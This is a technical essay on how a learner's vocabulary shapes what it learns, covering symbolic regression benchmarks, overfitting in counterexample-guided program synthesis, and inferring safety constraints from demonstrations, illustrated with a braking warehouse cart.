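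The gap was clearest on the four problems that needed an exponential. Removing the exponential instead of irrelevant terms did not change the rate of good fits, but it lowered strict recovery by 25 percentage points. The program had built a substitute from other terms, and this substitute worked only within the range of the data.

A better way to choose between candidate formulas cannot repair such a gap. On 24 biology problems, Yao and colleagues tried four ways to pick the final formula from a fixed pool, including one that used the test answers. All four solved the same 10 problems, because the pools for the other 14 contained no formula good enough to pass. More search helps when the operators are sufficient. On 30 problems that an earlier run had failed to solve, a longer evolutionary search with ordinary operators solved between 16 and 21, depending on the random seed.

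### Four formulas for the same pipes

Programs with identical operators can still disagree. de Franca and Kronberger (2025), in *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression*, compared their own program, SymRegg, with three others on real measurements. One dataset, Nikuradse 2, describes flow in rough pipes with a single input x. Every program had the same six operators (the four arithmetic operations, powers and reciprocals), the same limit on length and the same budget of 50,000 expressions. In the first run, their best formulas were:

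```
SymRegg:   |k1|^x + |x|^(1/x + k2)
Operon:    |k1|^(k2·x) · (k3 + k4·x) + k5·x
Tiny-GP:   k1 − |1/(x − k2) + k3|^k4
PAES:      1 / (k1 − |k2·x|^(|k3|^x))
```

Each k is a constant that the program fitted to the data separately for each formula. Operon and Tiny-GP are evolutionary programs, while PAES draws at random from a list of all expressions within the length limit.

With at most 12 symbols, the programs' mean squared error over 30 runs averaged 0.0017 for SymRegg, 0.0035 for Tiny-GP and 0.0051 for Operon. The best expression within that limit had an error of 0.0014. The data therefore favour some formulas over others, but many remain competitive. About one in every thousand expressions on the complete list had an error of 0.0045 or less, which is within 3.3 times the minimum.

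An engineer who accepts any formula whose error is below some threshold may therefore get a different formula from each program, and the differences can matter outside the measured range. As x grows, Tiny-GP's formula levels off at a constant, but Operon's has a term proportional to x.

### Language models and textbook formulas

A language model can generate formulas that a blind search would take a long time to reach. In systems such as LLM-SR, the prompt contains a description of the problem and the variable names, and the model generates the form of an equation as a short program. An optimiser fits the constants, and the resulting score is included in the prompt for the next version.

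The Feynman problems are a poor test of this because a model may have memorized the answers. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, sampled equations from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that its error on these problems dropped sharply within the first few attempts. They took this as a sign of recall, since a real search would improve more gradually.

They built 239 new problems to make recalling known formulas less useful. For 111 of these, they took a Feynman formula and solved it for a different variable. Doing the same to the cart's stopping distance, d = v²/(2b), would give v = √(2bd). The other 128, called LSR-Synth, mix familiar scientific terms with invented ones. A reaction rate might combine the ordinary term −kA², where A is a concentration, with the unusual kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Yao and colleagues used a version of LSR-Synth with 129 problems.

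At release, the best systems solved 31.5% of the rearranged formulas and 28.1% of the LSR-Synth problems. Scores for fit on LSR-Synth have risen since. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has one model play several roles, such as proposing equations and simplifying them. With Llama-3.1-8B, it fitted 48.3% of problems to within 1%, compared with 25.8% for the best earlier result with that model. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reached an average of 61.3% across three models by automatically optimising the prompts and the order of the steps. Both results are below the 77.7% that Yao and colleagues obtained from a fixed library without a language model.

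Recovery remains much lower than fit. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit recovery percentages for the methods it compares, so the fixed library's 19.8% is high by current standards. These figures depend on how each study decides whether two formulas match. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o, which compared formulas with their constants removed and agreed with human judges in 94.6% of 130 cases. Yao and colleagues asked another model ten times about each formula and accepted only a unanimous yes. The ten votes were split for 813 of 4,128 formulas, so a more lenient rule could have produced a noticeably higher score. Most of these experiments also used small or older language models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher.

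### What variable names add

Yao and colleagues also tested how much a language model's scientific knowledge contributes. They asked the model to propose terms, giving it either the real variable names and a description of the field, or anonymous names such as x1 and no description. They then added the proposed terms to the full library or to the polynomial one.

| Terms available to the program | Good fit | Right structure |
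|---|---|---|
| Full library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Full library and model's terms, real names | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Polynomials only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Polynomials and model's terms, anonymous names | 49.8% | 5.0% |
| Polynomials and model's terms, real names | 58.1% | 10.1% |

The model's suggestions made almost no difference to the full library, which already contained most of what the problems needed. They helped a great deal when the library had only polynomials. Much of that gain came without any scientific context, because the prompt asked for exponentials, logarithms and the other standard families, so the model was putting back operators that the researchers had taken out. Adding real names and a description of the field raised the rate of good fits by another 8 percentage points and doubled the share of formulas with the right structure.

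Li and colleagues give a language model more control over the vocabulary. In one version of their system, the model chooses the operators, the variables and the limits on nesting, and an ordinary symbolic regression program searches for formulas within those choices. The choices set the language bias, and the model can change them after seeing where the formulas fit badly.

None of this supplies a variable that nobody measured. Yao and colleagues discarded any proposed term that contained an undeclared variable, because the program had no data to evaluate it. A language model could probably suggest a term for water on the floor, which lengthens stopping distances, but a system like theirs would discard it if the cart's records had no column for moisture.

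### From equations to constraints

An engineer who learns a safety constraint has no true formula to compare it with and can measure only fit. In the operator experiments, fit was the score that changed least when a necessary operator was missing, so test data from the same range as the training data are a weak check on the vocabulary. Benchmarks are much less informative about missing variables, because their designers normally supply every variable in the formula.

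The scoring rules also don't transfer well to safety constraints. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ignore constant factors, which is reasonable when the aim is to discover the form of a law. But the cart's stopping distances on dry and wet floors, v²/4 and v²/2, differ only by a constant factor. A program that returned the dry-floor formula for wet-floor data would be scored as fully correct, and a cart that relied on that formula would hit people.

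In another respect the same rule is too strict. A constraint only has to put each state on the correct side of the boundary, and v² ≤ 4d permits exactly the same states as v ≤ 2√d because neither speed nor distance is negative. But a benchmark would count v² − 4d as a failure to recover v − 2√d, and vice versa, because neither their difference nor their ratio is constant.

A formula can also pass a test for good fit while being badly wrong in rare states. The test in Yao and colleagues' experiments allows large errors on almost 5% of the points. If 4% of the cart's test runs were on wet floors, the dry-floor formula would pass even if it predicted half the true stopping distance in all of those runs. Something similar happened in an experiment by Morales and Sheppard. The true formula was x⁴/(x⁴ + 1) + y⁴/(y⁴ + 1), which is close to 2 unless x or y is near zero. One program, TaylorGP, returned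 the constant 2, although the true value is 0 when both inputs are 0.

Small errors near the boundary can also be dangerous, depending on their direction. At 4 m/s on a dry floor, the cart needs 4 m to stop. A formula that is 1% too low gives 3.96 m, and a cart that starts braking at that distance reaches the person at √(16 − 4 × 3.96) = 0.4 m/s. A formula that is 1% too high only makes the cart brake 4 cm earlier than necessary. Squared error penalizes both mistakes equally. A benchmark for safety constraints would have to count dangerous permissions separately from needless prohibitions and take many of its test points from near the boundary.

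## Why larger grammars need more examples

An engineer can add missing operators to the grammar, but each one also lets the learner express more wrong rules, some of which will fit whatever examples the learner has. Program synthesis is a good place to measure this effect, because its tools usually work with a checker, a program that can prove a candidate right or find an input on which it fails.

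### How counterexample-guided synthesis works

In the usual loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes candidates and a checker returns counterexamples. The learner starts with no examples, so it can propose any candidate from the grammar. Each later candidate must agree with every counterexample so far, and the loop ends when the checker proves that the candidate meets the specification on every input.

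The University of Washington's *Theory*, a page of course notes, traces the loop on the sign function, which returns −1 for negative integers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive integers. The grammar is a template with five blanks:

```
if x < A then P, else if x > B then Q, else R
```

Each blank can be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 3⁵ = 243 programs. The loop needs three rounds:

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample |
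|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 0 | x = 5 should give 1 |
| 2 | 1 for positive numbers, otherwise 0 | x = −3 should give −1 |
| 3 | −1 for negative numbers, 1 for positive numbers, otherwise 0 | none |

A counterexample eliminates every program that fails on it, including programs the learner has not tried. The input 5 forces Q to be 1, which leaves 81 programs, and the input −3 forces P to be −1, which leaves 27. Only one of those 27 is correct. One of the others sets A to 0, B to 1 and R to 0, and wrongly returns 0 for x = 1. The learner happened to pick the correct program in round 3, but the two examples were not enough to show that it was correct.

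Solar-Lezama (2018) writes in *Introduction to Program Synthesis* that the method works best when a wrong candidate fails on many inputs. It works poorly for the condition x ≠ y + c, where the learner has to choose the constant c. Each pair of x and y rules out only the value c = x − y, so the method has to eliminate constants one at a time.

### Five tools and six grammars

In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) measured what happens to this loop when the grammar grows. They ran five leading tools (CVC4, EUSolver, LoopInvGen, SketchAC and Stoch) on 180 problems, for up to 30 minutes per run. In each problem, the tool has to find a loop invariant, a condition that is true when a program's loop starts, stays true after every pass, and guarantees the right result at the end. The cart's constraint, v² ≤ 4d, is similar because it stays true while the cart brakes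 on a dry floor and guarantees that the cart stops in time.

Each tool tried each problem with six grammars. All six grammars have variables, constants and the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and each one after the first adds something to the one before. The table also gives LoopInvGen's results on one problem, fib_19.

| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds on fib_19 | Time on fib_19 |
|---|---|---|---|
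| Equalities | = | failed | failed |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

Larger grammars let the tools solve some problems that they couldn't solve with smaller ones. But every tool also failed on problems that it could solve with a smaller grammar, and these failures became more common as the grammars grew. When the grammar allowed multiplication by a constant, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems, 18 of which it could solve with the Intervals grammar. LoopInvGen failed on 10 when the grammar allowed variables to be multiplied together, which the cart's rule (v × v) ≤ (4 × d) requires.

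A larger grammar can slow a tool down because each candidate takes longer to find, or because more of the candidates are wrong. To separate the two effects, Padhi and colleagues counted LoopInvGen's rounds. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same problem with different grammars, and the larger grammar was slower in 65% of the pairs. Among these slower runs, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67%, rose in 27% and fell in 6%. The larger search space was therefore the usual cause of a slowdown. The runs that needed more rounds are the evidence for overfitting, which here means choosing a candidate that fits the examples but violates the specification. These figures exclude failed runs because the number of rounds they would have needed is unknown.

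In fib_19, a short program starts with x = 0 and y = m, where m lies between 0 and n. It adds 1 to x until x reaches n, and once x is greater than m, it also adds 1 to y on each pass. The tool has to prove that y equals n at the end. With Polyhedra and with Peano, LoopInvGen arrived at exactly the same invariant:

(n ≥ y) and (y ≥ x) and ((m = y) or (x ≥ m and x ≥ y)).

The result uses none of Peano's extra operators, yet the tool needed 31 more counterexamples to find it. During the search, the tool tried conditions such as x²y > 1, which fit the examples but have little to do with the program.

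Even here, extra rounds explain only a small part of the slowdown. From Intervals to Peano, the number of rounds rises by a factor of 4.6, but the average time per round rises by a factor of about 46. For a tool with a fast checker, overfitting is therefore a smaller problem than the time each round takes. Overfitting matters more when each example is expensive, as it would be if every counterexample required a crash test.

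### Counting the wrong rules that fit

Padhi and colleagues define the *potential for overfitting* as the number of expressions in the grammar that agree with all the examples but violate the specification. For the sign function after two counterexamples, it is 26.

In the cart example, adding rules to the grammar raises the potential for overfitting. Suppose that on a dry floor the cart hits a test dummy 2 m ahead when moving at 4 m/s, but stops in time for a dummy 1 m ahead when moving at 2 m/s. If the grammar contains only the eight rules v ≤ 1 to v ≤ 8, two of them, v ≤ 2 and v ≤ 3, fit both tests. Both are wrong, so the potential for overfitting is 2. Suppose the grammar also includes the eight rules (v × v) ≤ (k × d), with k from 1 to 8. Those with k = 4, 5, 6 and 7 fit both tests, but only k = 4 is correct, so the other three raise the potential to 5.

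Adding operators to a grammar can increase the number of wrong rules that fit the examples, but can never reduce it. Any such rule in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one, where it still fits the same examples and violates the same specification.

A smaller grammar can still be worse. In the cart example, the smaller grammar contains no correct rule, so the learner is certain to be wrong. The number of wrong rules that fit the examples also doesn't determine which rule the learner will choose. If a grammar doesn't limit the length of rules, a single wrong rule that fits makes this number infinite, because the learner can write "the rule or the rule", and so on. Such a grammar is still usable if the learner's preference bias ranks a correct rule near the top.

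### The no-free-lunch theorem

Padhi and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently expressive grammar defeats any learner that is limited to a fixed number of counterexamples. They call a grammar *k-expressive* if it can express exactly k different functions. Two formulas that always give the same answer count once. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs, |Y| the number of possible outputs, and m a number of counterexamples smaller than |X|. The theorem concerns grammars that are k-expressive for some k greater than

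Σ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!, summed over i from 0 to m.

For every learner, such a grammar contains the solution to some problem that the learner cannot solve with m counterexamples, even if the checker chooses the most helpful ones.

With three inputs, two outputs and one counterexample, the bound is

3!/3! + (3! · 2)/2! = 1 + 6 = 7.

There are 2³ = 8 functions from three inputs to two outputs, so a grammar that can express all of them exceeds the bound. In the proof, the learner sees either no counterexample or one, which can be any of three inputs with either of two outputs, so there are seven possible histories. The learner is deterministic, so each history leads to one final candidate, and the learner can reach at most seven of the eight functions. It fails if the right answer is a function it can't reach. A different learner, such as one that always proposes that function first, would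 solve this problem but fail on another.

The theorem's bound for two counterexamples is 31, so it doesn't rule out two being enough for a grammar with eight functions. They are enough in this case if they are well chosen, because a learner can respond differently to the same pair depending on the order in which they arrive. A version of the theorem for infinitely many inputs applies only to grammars that can express uncountably many functions, which a grammar that builds finite expressions from a countable vocabulary cannot do.

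### Trying small grammars first

One remedy is to run several copies of a tool at once, each with a different grammar, and accept the first solution. Padhi and colleagues call this PLearn. Any solution from a smaller grammar also belongs to the larger one, so the only drawback is the extra computing time. With PLearn, all five tools failed less often at a given level of expressiveness, and failures tended to decrease as the grammars grew.

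The second method, hybrid enumeration, gets a similar result from a single copy. It searches combinations of a grammar and an expression size, starting with those that allow the fewest expressions, and never tries the same expression twice. For example, a grammar with 10 building blocks allows at most 10³ = 1,000 expressions of size 3, and one with 20 allows at most 20² = 400 of size 2, so the search tries size 2 in the larger grammar before size 3 in the smaller one. With the Peano grammar, PLearn typically used about 5.5 times as much total computing time as hybrid enumeration, which took about as long as the original LoopInvGen. On the 2018 competition problems, LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the winning version of LoopInvGen had solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

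Another approach is to tune the grammar on sample problems. *Gradient Descent over Metagrammars for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Chan, Polgreen and Seshia, 2020) starts from a metagrammar, a set of instructions for building a grammar for each problem, such as "add the function's arguments" or "add this operator". A program then removes one instruction at a time and keeps the version that solves the training problems best. After training on 144 problems, the solver CVC4 could solve 831 of 1,555 problems, up from 685, a net gain of 21%. Chan and colleagues report a gain of 26% because they count the 177 newly solved problems but don't subtract the 31 that CVC4 could no longer solve.

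Cautious pruning can be safer. *Grammar Filtering For Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) describes a neural network that removes symbols from the grammar before the search, and it caused no new timeouts. In inductive logic programming, *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* uses background knowledge to discard rules that cannot be part of the best hypothesis, whatever the examples are.

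All these methods aim to find solutions faster or more often. Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, aim for rules that generalise. Their input is a set of past learning problems, each with training examples and separate test examples. They look for a grammar in which the smallest expressions that fit each problem's training examples also pass its tests. A grammar can meet this condition by excluding a misleading rule or by making it longer than a correct one. They prove that, for a certain class of languages, an algorithm can always find such a grammar or report that none exists. The result is theoretical and does not cover new problems, but the goal suits the cart. If earlier carts had all needed stopping rules with v × v, a grammar chosen this way could make those rules short and rules such as v ≤ 3 long.

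### Language models as a source of preferences

A language model can supply preferences for a grammar that is too large to search evenly. In *Guided Tensor Lifting*, Li, de Souza Magalhães and colleagues (2025) translate old C programs into a specialised language for array calculations. They ask a model for ten translations and expect most to be wrong but close. They build a probabilistic grammar from these guesses, search it, and check that the result is equivalent to the original program. The method translates 99% of a large benchmark suite. In their worked example, multiplication gets a probability of 0.8 and addition 0.2. Subtraction and division get zero, which rules them out, so the model's guesses also impose a language bias.

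In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, Egolf and Tripakis (2026) use a language model's word-by-word probabilities to guide the learner in a counterexample loop. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the combination solved 30 of 32 problems, compared with 22 for the best version without a language model and none for the model alone.

Stronger models do well without such help. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 148 problems with grammars. It solved 143, compared with 137 for cvc5, the successor to CVC4. On another 171 problems, about communication protocols, GPT-5 solved 136 with the grammar and 149 without it. The increase is unsurprising because more answers count as correct without the grammar, but it shows that a grammar written to help a conventional search may not help a language model.

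A weak language bias does not necessarily lead to many failed attempts either. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes logical rules and a Prolog program tests them on examples. The model receives the allowed predicates but not the limits on rule length and number of variables that Popper, a conventional learner, receives. With each of three language models, the system solved all 30 problems in 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper. The rounds are not strictly comparable, because the model proposes three candidates in each round and receives all the examples at the start. Its training data may also have included similar problems, though the system still solved every problem when Benterki and colleagues replaced the predicates' names with meaningless labels.

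The models did not always keep to the declared vocabulary, and in one problem the system used an unlisted inequality test. A model may therefore not follow a grammar in its prompt unless a program enforces it. In Egolf and colleagues' protocol experiments, GPT-5's answers always conformed to the grammar, but about 30% of a smaller model's answers did not.

### Learning without a checker

Padhi and colleagues point out that their notion of overfitting does not apply when the examples are the whole specification, because any program that fits them counts as correct. Safety constraints learned from data are usually specified this way. A counterexample loop would reject the cart rule (v × v) ≤ (7 × d) with one more round, but a learner that has only the two crash tests may return it as the final answer. The rule lets the cart approach at 4 m/s until the person is 2.3 m away. Even if the cart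 then brakes fully, it hits the person at about 2.6 m/s.

Learning a safety constraint from ordinary records is also harder than the theorem assumes, because the learner must avoid every dangerous mistake using only the examples in those records. Machine learning systems usually have to learn from whatever examples they get too, but they are allowed a few mistakes. Program synthesis requires a result with no mistakes, but a checker helps by supplying examples chosen to expose the learner's errors.

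Some of the problems Chan and colleagues gave CVC4 consisted only of input-output examples. When they added the constants from each problem to the grammar, CVC4 solved 556 of these 705 problems instead of 244. They discounted the improvement because the larger grammar let CVC4 "solve" a problem by writing out a table of the examples. A cart rule learned this way would permit exactly the speeds and distances at which a test had succeeded.

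A preference for short rules does not reliably prevent this. On one of Benterki and colleagues' problems, which had no negative examples, GPT-5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every test. If the cart's data included no crashes or near misses, the shortest rule that fits would permit everything.

More data helps only if it includes the cases that matter. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses the fact that if an event occurs in a fraction r of runs, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. If 1% of the cart's runs are on wet floors, the chance that 100 runs include no wet floor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

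In Aguilar Martín's experiments, language models wrote programs to predict how a simulated cart moves, and a program was acceptable if it reproduced the sampled runs. A wall stood between the cart and a large reward. Whenever the sample contained no collision with the wall, the models wrote an acceptable program that left the wall out. A planner using this program drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because the program predicted a large reward on the other side. So an agent can often end up in a state that is rare in the data if it has a reason to go there.

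When the sample included contacts, GPT-5 models found the exact rule for the wall or a similar one-dimensional stop in 105 of 111 attempts. They failed in all 156 attempts at two-dimensional regions, such as a disc, often writing a threshold on one variable instead. But when Aguilar Martín told them the disc's form and location, they worked out the missing constant in all 20 trials. A narrow and correct grammar would help a learner in the same way.

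An engineer can partly make up for the missing checker by choosing tests that the remaining rules classify differently. After the cart's first two tests, six rules still fit. A run at 4 m/s with the dummy 3.5 m ahead ends in a crash, which eliminates k = 5, 6 and 7. Another run at 4 m/s with the dummy 4.5 m ahead ends in a safe stop, which eliminates v ≤ 2 and v ≤ 3 and leaves only the correct rule.

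These tests can distinguish only between rules that the grammar contains, and only under the conditions tested. If every test is on a dry floor, the tests will confirm v² ≤ 4d each time. A solver will also prove that rule correct if its specification assumes dry-floor braking.

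## Learning constraints from safe behaviour

Recordings of safe driving contain no violations. Suppose someone steers the warehouse cart for a week on a dry floor and hits nobody. The rule "forbid every state that the recordings do not show" fits the recordings, but so do "forbid nothing" and every other rule that permits the recorded states. A demonstration on its own can therefore eliminate only rules that are too strict, and eliminating those that are too lax takes other evidence, such as a crash test.

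To eliminate lax rules, inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes that the driver was trying to do well at a known task. If the driver passed up a better way of doing it, that way was probably forbidden. This inference depends on an accurate description of the task. For example, a driver may slow down near people only to stop boxes from sliding off the cart. If the learner's reward counts only time, the learner will wrongly infer a constraint on speed near people.

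Some methods avoid assuming a known reward by forbidding nearly everything not shown. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe one by Lindner and colleagues that limits the agent to mixtures of the safe trajectories it has seen. Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited in this way may do very badly at a new task.

### Counting cheaper routes as forbidden

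*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers constraints by assuming that the expert took the best permitted route. The method requires the expert's objective, such as minimising path length, as well as a model of how the machine moves and the start and end of each task. For each demonstration, it samples other trajectories that respect the known limits and do better than the expert on that objective. If the assumption holds, each of these trajectories must contain at least one forbidden state.

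The method then divides the space into cells and gives each cell a 1 if it is forbidden and a 0 if it is safe. Suppose a driver takes the cart the long way round when a shorter route leads through cells X and Y. Then X + Y ≥ 1, meaning at least one of the two cells is forbidden. If another recording shows the cart crossing X, then X = 0 and Y must be 1. A solver applies the same reasoning to many cells and trajectories. To test whether the evidence proves a cell forbidden, the solver sets that cell to 0 and looks for a solution consistent with the recordings. If there is none, the cell must be forbidden.

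A long trajectory that scores better on the task objective than the demonstration is weak evidence, because any of its states could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary only a short piece of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If the new trajectory scores better and differs in only one state, that new state is the forbidden one.

They measured how much this helps in a 25-cell grid where the task is always to take the shortest permitted path. Such a grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells.

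| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also explain the detours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the expert has visited 17 cells. Each of the other eight may be safe or forbidden, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of forbidden cells. The expert's detours rule out all but three. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish between these three, because no task has a shorter path that passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

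Chou and colleagues also prove that if a machine moves at most Δx between consecutive recorded states, a learner can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden region. Such a proof needs a trajectory that scores better on the task's objective than the demonstration and on which every other state is known to be safe. The state just before the forbidden one is therefore safe, so the forbidden one is at most one step inside the region.

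For example, suppose the cart must stay out of a 3 m × 3 m square of floor, moves at up to 4 m/s, and records its position ten times a second. It covers at most 0.4 m between recordings, so the most the learner can prove unsafe is a band 0.4 m wide around the inside of the square. The 2.2 m × 2.2 m middle, 54% of the area, remains unproven. This matters because the learner often recovers only part of the band, and a cart with the same step length is sure not to jump over it only if the band is complete. When the cost is path length, for instance, the learner can prove little along a long straight edge, because no shorter path has just one state inside the square.

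A grammar fills such gaps. "The cart is outside this rectangle" covers the middle of the square as well as the band, although the data support only the band. The vocabulary therefore determines what the learner concludes about states for which it has no evidence.

A well-chosen feature can also greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In one of Chou and colleagues' experiments, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips wherever the slope is 0.05 or more. Given slope as its only feature, divided into steps of 0.005, the learner recovered the limit exactly from a single trajectory. With map coordinates instead, one trajectory would have revealed little about hills the robot never came near. However, the method did not discover that slope was the relevant quantity, because Chou and colleagues had chosen it in advance.

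Real drivers rarely take the best route, so in a driving simulator experiment, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human's. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that it was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. The learner still found the obstacle's approximate position, but its error was the largest in any of their experiments.

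### A two-player game

Kim and colleagues replace the sampling of cheaper trajectories with a game between two programs. A policy player looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint. A constraint player then chooses a new constraint c, from a given class, that makes

Σⱼ [J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)]

as large as possible, apart from a term that keeps its choices stable. Here πⱼ is the policy from round j, π_E is the expert's policy, and J(π, c) is the expected amount by which a policy violates c over a run. So the constraint player looks for a constraint that the learner's policies have broken often and the expert has broken rarely.

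Suppose the class contains only the eight rules (v × v) ≤ (k × d), with k from 1 to 8. The policy player starts without a constraint, and its cart races past people. The constraint player responds with the strictest rule that the driver never broke, because the racing cart violates that rule the most. If the driver's recordings include approaches right at the dry-floor limit, this is the correct rule, k = 4.

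But if every recorded trip turns off into a side aisle before it comes near anyone, the driver may never have exceeded v² = 2d. The constraint player then chooses k = 2, which is needlessly strict. A driver on an urgent delivery down the main aisle would have driven right up to the limit, and adding that task to the data rules out k = 2 and k = 3. Using several tasks helps because a shared constraint must permit what the expert did in all of them, and each task gives the expert a reason to visit new states.

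Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with ten tasks. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalised for doing so. A neural network trained on one task's demonstrations learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks, one per task, and combining their outputs did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

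Recovering an arbitrary constraint exactly requires far more data. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can do so if it sees as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert gives up some reward because of the constraint. Ten speeds, ten distances and three actions make 300 pairs, so the cart would need 300 suitable tasks, whereas one drive at the limit was enough with the eight product rules.

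Kim and colleagues also give a more modest guarantee for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, so a larger grammar that squares the number of candidates only about doubles the number of tasks. However, the guarantee assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates. If safety depends on whether the floor is wet and no candidate mentions water, the guarantee does not apply, however many tasks the learner sees.

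Their single-task experiments depended on a similar choice. A simulated four-legged robot had to keep its speed below 0.75 in one experiment and stay on one side of a line in another. The learner recovered both constraints, but Kim and colleagues had restricted it to linear functions of speed for the speed limit and linear functions of position for the line.

The two groups disagree about whether recovery should be the aim. Kim and colleagues call it "a red herring on realistic problems", because an agent needs the constraint to be right only where pursuing its reward would take it. That is a good reason not to demand recovery when a robot's tasks will resemble the recorded ones. It is less convincing when engineers will read, approve and reuse a symbolic rule, since a new task may take the robot to states where nobody has checked the rule.

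### Collisions and stopping limits

The cart's stopping limit forbids every state from which a collision has become unavoidable, not only the collisions themselves. Control engineers call this set of states a backward reachable tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning from demonstrations approximates this set rather than the failures themselves.

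This is convenient for the cart, because the stopping limit is the rule its controller needs. But the limit depends on the cart's brakes as well as on what people want to prevent. A rule learned from a cart that brakes at 2 m/s² is dangerous for one that brakes at 1 m/s², even though both must avoid the same collisions.

The paper proposes learning a constraint from each of several machines with different dynamics and keeping only what all of them forbid. Carts that brake at 1, 2 and 4 m/s² would give the forbidden sets v² > 2d, v² > 4d and v² > 8d, whose common part is v² > 8d. Adding carts with stronger brakes would shrink the common part towards the collision itself. A controller could not use this common part directly as a speed limit, because it would let every cart drive as fast as the one with the best brakes. Each cart's controller would have to work out a stopping limit from the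 collision constraint and that cart's braking rate.

### What symbolic learners can express

Chou and colleagues' method returns a grid of cells, and Kim and colleagues' method usually returns a neural network. Several other methods return formulas whose vocabularies differ considerably.

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) start by forbidding everything the expert did not demonstrate, then loosen the rule. Their program builds a decision tree that encloses the expert's data in boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit on some features, and forbids everything outside them. An agent then trains for reward under this rule while the program counts how often the agent breaks each part of it. The program removes the parts that the agent hardly ever breaks, on the assumption that the expert had no reason to enter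 the regions they forbid.

In the introductory example, an agent crosses a unit square from the bottom left to the top right, and the experts go around a forbidden rectangle. The tree produces a formula with six alternatives. Pruning leaves one, which forbids states with x between 0.1 and 0.7 and y above 0.3. The pruned formula no longer forbids the right-hand margin, where x is above 0.9. No expert went there either, but the margin offered the agent little reward. It might offer more if the agent had another goal, so the pruned rule depends on the task.

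Their transfer experiments show how much the learned rules depend on the task. The rules learned when a simulated robot had to push a box past hazards were stricter than those learned when it only had to reach a goal. In the goal task, the pushing rules cut the cost of violations from 27.9 to 4.5, but reward also fell, from 13.9 to 0.5. The goal rules roughly doubled the cost in the pushing task, from 26.2 to 54.5.

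Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of traffic on German motorways. Agents that followed them left the road and collided less often than agents with a hand-designed reward. Some of the rules are sensible, such as minimum distances to the edges of the road. But one forbids driving slower than 20.67 m/s (about 74 km/h), even though cars would have to do so in a traffic jam. Another, which Baert and colleagues call debatable, pushes cars into a lane further to the left.

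The learned minimum gap to the car ahead is 18.83 m at any speed. A car at the learned speed limit of 47.47 m/s covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. Like the cart's threshold vocabulary, the tree compares one feature at a time with a constant. It could approximate a gap that grows with speed in several steps, but it learned a single constant.

A more flexible kind of predicate compares a weighted sum of features with a constant. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens use a neural network whose first layer learns such predicates and whose later layers combine them with "and" and "or". For the cart, such predicates could express the rule (v ≤ 4 and v ≤ d), with speed in m/s and distance in metres. The rule permits no dangerous state on a dry floor, because v²/4 ≤ v ≤ d whenever it holds. With a person up to 4 m away, it forbids 25% of the safe states using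 one slanted boundary and one threshold. The six threshold predicates forbade about 27%.

The network needs examples of both permitted and forbidden states, so the program generates the forbidden ones. It trains an agent without constraints, then labels the states this agent visits as probably forbidden if they look unlike the expert's. On a small navigation task, the network learned to forbid states with x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. The overlap between this region and the true forbidden region (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.86. It fell to 0.81 when 10% of the recorded experts ignored the constraint, to 0.67 at 20% and to 0.40 at 30%.

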